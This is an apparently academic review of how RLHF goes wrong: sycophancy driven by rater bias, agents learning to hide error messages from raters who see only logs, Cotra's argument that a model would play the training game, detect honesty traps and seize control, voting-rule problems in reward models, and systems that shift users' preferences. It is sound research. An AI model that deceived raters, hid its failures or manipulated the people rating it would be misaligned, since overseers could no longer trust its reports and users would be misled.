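Optimisation amplifies a gap in scores but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues traced the gap to one kind of comparison, in which a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, and then average over pairs:

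$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. If raters behave as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes and the developer has unlimited data, $B(x)$ equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. The one-point gap in the example above corresponds to raters choosing agreement 73% of the time. With a much weaker bias, where raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, but a 20% starting share of agreeing responses still grows to 31% at $\beta = 3$ and 65% at $\beta = 10$.

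Careless mistakes are less harmful than biased ones. Suppose raters would pick the correction 90% of the time, but in a fifth of comparisons they aren't paying attention and choose at random. They then pick the correction 82% of the time, and its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Training still moves the policy towards the correction, but more slowly.

The logarithm in $B(x)$ gives lopsided comparisons extra influence, so $B(x)$ can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B(x)$ is slightly negative, so gentle training would make agreement rarer. When raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a positive $B(x)$ guarantees a positive gap only if it is large compared with the error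 in the fit.

This bias favours whatever the user believes. Raters might reward agreement both with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and with one who thinks it is a triumph. A developer can't remove the bias by balancing the two sides of each debate in the training data, because the reward model can learn from both sides that agreeing with the user is good.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters choose answers that agree with the user. A rater may know that the user is wrong but find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that seems true. The second explanation leads them to conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. Thumbs-up ratings from users are judgments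 of this kind. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, but they note that their general explanation is consistent with OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Gaps in real reward models, and a penalty for agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, as in the example about muscle and fat. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

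On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections. The figure was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. On most prompts, corrections scored higher, so optimisation should make a policy more accurate on those prompts.

The researchers checked this by dividing the prompts by which group of answers scored higher, then applying best-of-$N$ sampling to a different model. As $N$ grew, that model agreed with users more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This partly follows from the setup, because they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and choose the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on answers written on instruction can predict what happens when a model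 answers without that instruction. The researchers also found that a version of a published model that had been through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the published model. Later experiments measure sycophancy in additional trained models.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect writing style. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and a reward model may score that style highly whatever the answer claims. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't control for length or intensity of sentiment. The figure also may not apply to commercial reward models, which they note are often much larger and trained on private data.

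They propose to correct the reward directly. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\beta}$, so $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty cancels the one-point advantage, and the policy still agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty therefore disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

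The penalty is hard to apply. The developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and to have a detector that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it. The detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them. Working out a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would also be impractical, so the researchers suggest a single average value. They didn't train a model with their penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling. Their proofs also assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

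### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the muscle example, the rater sees the whole answer. This is becoming less typical, because AI systems now browse websites, run software and edit files, and the person judging the result may see only a summary or a log. Lang and colleagues asked what RLHF teaches a system when the rater sees only part of what it did. They generously assumed that the rater has stable values and knows that some information is missing. Their rater considers what might have produced an observation and judges by the average value of those possibilities.

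Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability the rater then gives to some possible course of events $s'$. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were based on $s$ itself. With unlimited data it learns the following, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

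$G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good things look to the rater. Training favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, regardless of its average $G$. The same holds for Direct Preference Optimization.

Lang and colleagues describe two resulting failures. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy would, and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less than they would underestimate the truly best one, but the policy is actually worse because it gives up something of value to make its good work visible. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

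They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. Therefore the average overestimate must rise, the average underestimate must fall, or both must happen.

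In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater reads only the log. If the installation works, the log looks the same with or without that command. If it fails with the errors hidden, the log shows nothing, just as if the agent had never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that success has a value of 4, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. When the log shows nothing, a trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and a suspicious one puts it at 80%.

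| What the agent does | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Feedback from the trusting rater trains the agent to hide its errors, even if the agent has no intention to deceive, because hiding them earns more reward. With these numbers, the suspicious rater prevents the problem, as would any rater who put the chance of a hidden failure above one half.

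In other tasks, however, a rater's suspicion can make the agent's behaviour worse. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the agent can choose to print a long log that the user would rather not read. A rater who doubts that silence means success will reward the long log, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, the agents switched behaviour at almost exactly the levels of trust that the theory predicted. In principle, a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it could avoid both errors, but would hardly need the log to judge the agent's work.

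### When better information helps

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a real case of deceptive inflation. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This made a real grasp look different from an empty one and didn't require a new learning algorithm.

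Lang and colleagues cite a theorem that explains why this can work. If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, unlimited comparisons reveal the true value of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. But the researchers could add the lines only because they had noticed the trick. If they had also relied on the flat picture to check the result, they might have recorded the trick as a success.

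Where raters can't see everything, a developer could try to model what they see and believe, and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The remaining failure comes from information that the comparisons don't contain. Because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, raters' choices reveal only an average of the two values. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors hidden, and undervalues success with errors shown, can fit every comparison perfectly. An agent trained on it would learn to hide errors even though the developer had modelled the rater correctly. In general, the comparisons can't distinguish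 the true values $G$ from

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any pattern of values, consistent with some reward function, that averages to zero under every belief the rater might form. When no such pattern exists except zero, as in the task with the long log, the comparisons settle the matter, and small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small errors in the result. But a developer would still have to know those beliefs fairly well. Lang and colleagues concede that in a complex setting people don't form beliefs about everything that might have happened, only about a few features they care about. They suggest paying for full information on some of the comparisons, or finding ways for raters to question the system about what it did.

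### Does feedback reward looking good over being good?

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagined a model trained on human feedback across many kinds of task until it could do scientific research by itself. Such a model would understand its own training and the psychology of the people judging it. When those people were wrong and the model knew better, it would get more reward by telling them what they already believed. In her example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would be rewarded for keeping quiet about the Earth's motion around the Sun. She argued that, over many such cases, training would favour a strategy she calls "playing the training game", in which the model does whatever earns reward and is honest only when that earns reward.

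Cotra thought better raters wouldn't remove this incentive. They would reward fewer falsehoods, but the model would then get more reward by finding the mistakes they still made. If the developer set traps to catch dishonesty, the model would get more reward by working out when it was in one. Consistent honesty could at best match the reward from being dishonest when that gets more reward, and only if training contained no situation where the model could tell that dishonesty would be rewarded more. Some researchers reply that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy, which training might favour even if it got somewhat less reward. Cotra didn't find the versions she had heard convincing, and thought it risky to depend on them.

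She then argues that such a model would probably try to take control from people. Her conclusion depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that companies take only basic precautions. She adopted the first and third to make the argument clear and didn't claim that they were true. She also set aside more advanced supervision, such as using AI systems to help people check other AI systems, or giving feedback on a model's internal reasoning.

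The narrower claim about feedback needs far fewer assumptions. Raters can reward only what they see and believe, so in that sense feedback always rewards looking good. It rewards looking good *over* being good only when the answer that looks better is actually worse. That requires raters to err in a consistent direction and the policy to produce answers that benefit from the error. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, corrections, which were the accurate answers, scored higher on 60–70% of prompts. Their theory also implies that a rare kind of answer becomes common only slowly under moderate optimization pressure. That might not hold for a model that could reason about its raters, because it could work out which falsehoods they would reward instead of finding one by chance. The theorems don't cover this part of Cotra's argument, which depends on how capable the model is.

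When raters make mistakes because they lack information, giving them more solves the problem if it lets them distinguish a good outcome from one that only looks good. The lines in the robot's scene did this, and a reliable reference would do the same for a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat. Better information doesn't help when a rater knows the truth and still chooses the answer that will please the user.

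## Theory: whose judgments count when people disagree

Raters can disagree even when none of them is mistaken and they all see the whole answer. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, some raters will want the chatbot to call it a personal choice, and others will want it to set out the arguments. The reward model gives each answer only one score, so fitting it determines whose preference prevails. Reward learning is therefore a voting rule, though it is rarely described as one.

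### The voting rule inside the reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, their values or how they read the instructions. They proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

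The reason lies in a condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace back to work from the 1920s. For every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

where the sums run over the other candidate answers $z$. The left-hand side is the number of rivals that the scores predict $y$ will beat with an average rater, and the right-hand side is the number it really beats, which is its Borda count. One set of scores often can't match the raters' split on every pair, but the best fit matches each answer's total. Answers with higher totals therefore get higher scores. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, samples every pair equally often and can give each answer any score, so it describes real reward models only approximately.

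Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers to the question about meat. Answer A says in one line that eating meat is a personal choice, B gives the main arguments, and C gives the same arguments at greater length. Of the raters, 55% like short answers and rank A over B over C. The other 45% want arguments and rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Points from the 55% | Points from the 45% | Borda count | Fitted score |
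|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B wins by 1.45 to 1.10. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% would. Optimisation then widens B's lead over A. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, training at $\beta = 3$ makes it give B 82% of the time and A 17%.

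### Compromise, majority and near-copies

Some people would welcome this result, because every rater puts B first or second, while 45% put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which is a reasonable aim for a product that millions of people share. Supporters of majority rule will object that B loses a straight vote against A. Critics also complain that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

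The result also depends on C, a long-winded near-copy of B that every rater ranks below B. If the developer had sampled only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. Adding C earns B an extra point from every rater. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that near-copies badly affect the Borda count and that a chatbot may often produce them. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to define how close two answers are. Elections rarely have this problem because their list of candidates is fixed. In RLHF, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the possible answers form a vast space and the model changes as the data comes in.

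Developers can also change the voting rule without intending to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model, and treat the minority judgments as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so the outcome would reverse and A would come first.

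In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking either follows one person or breaks at least one of a short list of modest requirements. The Borda count, as shown above, breaks the requirement that the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on what people think of C. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each put a different option first.

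### A preference that every rater shares

Economists and mathematicians study such rules in a field called social choice theory. They often judge a rule by axioms, or requirements that a good rule should meet. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against two axioms. The first, unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies when a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers and the reward model can represent that ranking. The reward model must then produce it.

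In the meat example, the fitted scores break the majority axiom, because the majority agrees with the ranking A over B over C on every pair and the scores give a different ranking. The unanimity axiom holds as long as the model can give each answer any score. But a reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that answers share. Ge and colleagues studied models that score an answer by adding up fixed features with learned weights. They proved that fitting such a model in the standard way can break both axioms, even if the developer has every rater's complete ranking and such a model could reproduce each one individually.

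A simplified version of their counterexample shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model can use only two features, detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of raters like detail and care even more about warmth, while the rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. All raters would prefer an answer that was slightly less detailed and slightly warmer. But most comparisons involve answers that differ greatly in detail, and the best-fitting scores for those answers depend on detail alone. The fit gives detail a positive weight and warmth almost none, so the reward model gives a lower score to the answer that every rater prefers.

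This model is a simplification, because many developers train the features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the unanimity failure to richer reward models. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both axioms, though they stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Others have since tried to make such rules practical. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du constructed training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that a developer can choose a rule deliberately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that broke the two axioms less often than the standard fit on both synthetic and real comparisons.

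### Strength of feeling

Neither axiom accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a small nuisance and 10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. If the assistant initially mentioned the grant half the time, training at $\beta = 3$ would reduce that to less than 2%.

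Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard fit ranks answers by their average value if people disagree in the same pattern about every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because users differ far more over it than over most content. They also proved that no method can always recover the correct order from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that averages are always the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

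Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare this can cost. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user chooses by a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula. A number $\eta$ sets how sharply users choose (the paper calls it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with optimisation pressure). The loss is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method delivers. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a loss below

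$$D = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

For RLHF without the penalty for straying from the starting model, they could guarantee only that the loss is at most $D^2$.

| $\eta$ | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method ($D$) | Guarantee for RLHF ($D^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
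| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The losses grow with $\eta$ because sharper choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. At $\eta = 5$, suppose one answer is worth 1 to a tenth of users and nothing to the rest, who value every other answer at 0.044. The enthusiasts almost always choose their favourite, but each has only one vote, and the other users vote against it only slightly more often than not. Every comparison therefore comes out at 50/50, so the data can't identify the favourite, even though it is worth two and a half times as much on average as any other answer.

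These are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about the typical loss. With the penalty, RLHF's worst case is much worse and grows exponentially with $\eta$. However, the proof relies on raters comparing answers in very different proportions from those the starting model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the proportions match.

They found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best worst-case guarantee for average welfare, $D$, with or without the penalty. Without using scores, it looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy's answers would beat more than half the time. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer some of the time. But in the meat example it would always give A, and it would still leave out the Pell Grant. Because the guarantee is for average welfare, it doesn't protect a particular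 minority that loses a vote.

### Raters with a reason to misreport

So far the raters have been honest, but under the Borda count they can gain by lying. In the meat example, the 55% can make A win by pretending to rank B last. A then gets 1.10 points, C gets 1.00 and B gets 0.90. If the 45% expect this, they can pretend to prefer C to B, because they would rather have C than A. C then wins with 1.45 points, although every rater prefers B to C.

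Ratings on a scale have the same problem if the developer averages them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and the third thinks it deserves 3. The third rater can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by giving it 0 instead. Using the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate, since the median is 6 either way.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much harm dishonest raters could do, assuming that raters' values are weighted sums of known features. For one published method, they showed that a single rater can, in the worst case, make the policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Methods that completely prevent such manipulation can also serve the group badly. A classic theorem implies that if honesty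 is always a rater's best strategy, the method must either follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed options. With $k$ raters, such a method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare.

One proposed compromise estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. This leaves raters little to gain from lying, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, the method assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which may not be possible in real answers.

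These results are about incentives and don't show that raters act on them. A contractor who supplies a few hundred comparisons out of many thousands has little influence and probably knows little about how the developer combines them. Users who organise to press thumbs-down on certain answers are a more plausible threat.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should combine people's judgments in a separate step, using a rule they choose openly. In one proposal, several people rank the answers to each prompt, a stated voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then uses it to simulate the votes of a representative population. The simulated vote could take place each time the chatbot answers, and could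 select several answers for the chatbot to present together.

The proposals don't settle whose judgments to count or which rule to use to combine them. Simulated voters would be only as accurate as the model that simulates them. If the rule were published, outsiders could at least see how it affected the outcome and argue for a different rule. Public surveys and assemblies could inform that choice.

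### Modelling disagreement, or dividing the users

A developer could instead train a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, rather than one number, with a wider range where raters disagree more. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which comparisons were which. The models' estimates showed much more unexplained variation on the combined data than on either part alone, so the method had detected the conflict between the two goals.

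They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, the better of their two models preferred the harmful answer in 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models. The conflict they tested was also between two sets of instructions, which is simpler than a conflict between people's values. Judging an answer by its lowest scores gives the most weight to whoever dislikes it most. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but on a contested moral question it could leave only answers that say very little.

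A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences. This requires knowing who made which comparisons, because the developer can't identify the groups from single anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions. The developer could then show users an answer from each group's model, or let them choose a model. But if everyone has to share one policy, the developer still needs a voting rule to combine the groups' scores.

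Personalisation goes further by fitting the reward to each user. No single user can supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so these methods learn a few dimensions along which people differ and place each user on them after a handful of choices. This would settle the meat example, since each user would get the answer they prefer, either one line or the arguments. It would also help in the Pell Grant example if the assistant could tell which students needed the information. But a user who rewards agreement would get a model fitted to agree, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what users see and reinforce what they already believe.

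Fitting a model to each user's preferences also can't settle disputes where one person's answer affects someone else. If a restaurant owner asks for fake reviews of a competitor, a model fitted to the owner's preferences would write them, and the competitor would have no say. Conitzer and colleagues point to similar limits on giving each group its own AI system. A government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

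## Theory: values that change, partly because of the system

A chatbot fitted to one user needs no voting rule, but it still learns from that user's approval, and people can approve of an answer without valuing its result. A student who asks for help with an essay may press thumbs-up on a finished draft and later regret never having learned to write one. The student rated the draft accurately by their own judgment at the time, but before they could know how they would feel about the result.

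### Approval and value

People's choices reflect moods, habits and mistakes as well as values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess player. A learning method that assumes people choose what they want would infer from the bad moves that the player is trying to lose. It would also infer that people who click on misleading headlines want more of them.

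*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) lists what a single choice between two answers might express: a deep moral commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to steer the system's later behaviour. The choice looks the same in each case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further data would tell these apart. That claim is too strong for whims, which tend to cancel out across many choices, and a developer could also ask raters for their reasons. It holds better for misunderstandings that raters share.

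If approval is the wrong target, AI researchers need another one. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 listed six targets that AI researchers often confuse: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed, their interests or well-being, and their values. The student's instruction was to write the essay, for example, but it may have been in their interest to learn how to write it themselves.

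Many AI researchers take human preferences as the standard for alignment, a view that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preferentism. On this view, an aligned system satisfies one person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many people, as far as possible. The view has the advantage that people decide for themselves what is good for them. It is also mathematically convenient, because preferences that meet a few consistency conditions can be written as a single score for each outcome.

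Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often have no settled ranking to report. Someone choosing between a demanding career and time with their children may find no common measure for the two, and may form a preference only by weighing reasons. The theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, such as a restaurant owner's wish for fake reviews of a competitor. A defender could answer the first objection by allowing gaps or ranges in the scores, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend research on such methods. The second objection is harder to answer without another standard.

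A second tradition looks to what people would want under better conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, and in 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". This explains what went wrong for the student, who would have chosen differently with the exam in mind. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, nobody can put a rater in such a state, and Firth's observer would have to be omniscient. The developer would have to infer the ideal preferences from flawed choices, which requires a theory of people's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this theory can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because the same choices also fit the absurd hypothesis that people consistently try to get what they don't want. The developer must therefore add assumptions,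 and may overrule users based on what it assumes they would prefer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a third standard, that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects. A good tutor, for example, doesn't hand over finished essays, even to students who would like them. Raters would then judge whether an answer meets the standard for a tutor rather than whether they like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for confusing the two. Their proposal is easiest to apply to roles that people already understand. A general-purpose assistant has no long-established professional code, and writing one again raises the question of whose judgments count. The researchers present the idea as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

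### A model in which the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later requests unhealthy food. Eventually she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

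Standard reinforcement learning can't represent this problem because it uses a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind to the things that the system's actions can affect. Their model has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the system. $\Theta$ is the set of possible states of mind of the person, including their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgment. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that the person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to an action $a$ that takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person's state of mind from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. An action can therefore change the state of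 mind in which the person scores the next action.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. His scores are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
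| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer adds up the scores over $H$ steps, and Bob gives each score in the state of mind he has at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or $100H - 200$ in total. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). The original Bob would give ten steps of conspiracy theories a score of −1,000.

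The developer never asked for Bob to change. But ordinary training doesn't record which $\theta$ a reward came from, so a score from the new Bob counts the same as one from the old Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the system can permanently move them from one to the other. If the changed person can give a higher average score per step than the unchanged person would, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring policy is to change them.

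Adding up scores can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 at first, then 25 and 20 once influenced. They prefer inaction by 5 points either way. But the influenced person scores everything higher, so over ten steps, influencing them at every step but the last earns 185, while constant inaction earns 50. Adding the two sets of scores together treats them as if they were on a common scale, and that comparison may be meaningless.

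### Which systems have this incentive

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks or viewing time come close to this model, since the clicks come from users whose tastes the recommendations may have changed. Chatbots fit it less well. In standard RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare the method to trusting the person as they are after the system has acted on them. They acknowledge that this stretches the idea of a changed preference, and that the comparison depends on idealised assumptions. Training also creates an incentive to sway whoever gives the feedback. If that is a paid rater judging someone else's conversation, users are affected only if the same techniques work on them. If users rate answers themselves, for example with a thumbs-up button, the incentive is to sway them directly.

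Standard RLHF also scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't reward a plan spread over several steps, like the one that changed Bob. That gives some protection, but a single step can be enough to influence someone. A misleading headline can win a click today even if it makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system trained on longer-term results would do better here, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce such clickbait. The paper finds no horizon that removes every incentive to influence people.

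Repeated retraining can also lengthen the horizon without anyone intending it. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session, and the developer repeatedly retrains the predictor on what users did under those recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough and the environment stays stable, the site ends up with the same policy that long-range planning would have found. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on whether users returned the following week could have a similar result. Experiments with simulated users have since shown that models can learn to manipulate the users who rate them.

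### Whose judgment should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's selves the system should serve, and test them on Bob's case and several others. One is the case of Derek, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and an AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate life as a poet once he had it. The table shows the best policy in each case, with Bob starting in his original state of mind.

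| Whose judgment counts | Paper's name | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment, added up | Real-time reward | Shown conspiracy theories | Left alone |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Myopic reward | Left alone | Pushed towards poetry |
| The person at the start | Initial reward | Left alone | Pushed towards poetry |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Natural shifts reward | Left alone | Pushed towards poetry |
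| The person at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Constrained real-time reward | Left alone | Left alone |
| The person at the end | Final reward | Shown conspiracy theories | Pushed towards poetry until the last step |
| One self that the developer picks | Privileged reward | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every possible self, each with a veto | ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone |

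A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's judgments, each made with the values he has at the time, is rewarded for turning him into someone easier to please, even though it seems natural to trust the person living through each moment. A system that ignored the future would have no such incentive, but it would still use clickbait and would be worse at anything that takes time, such as teaching.

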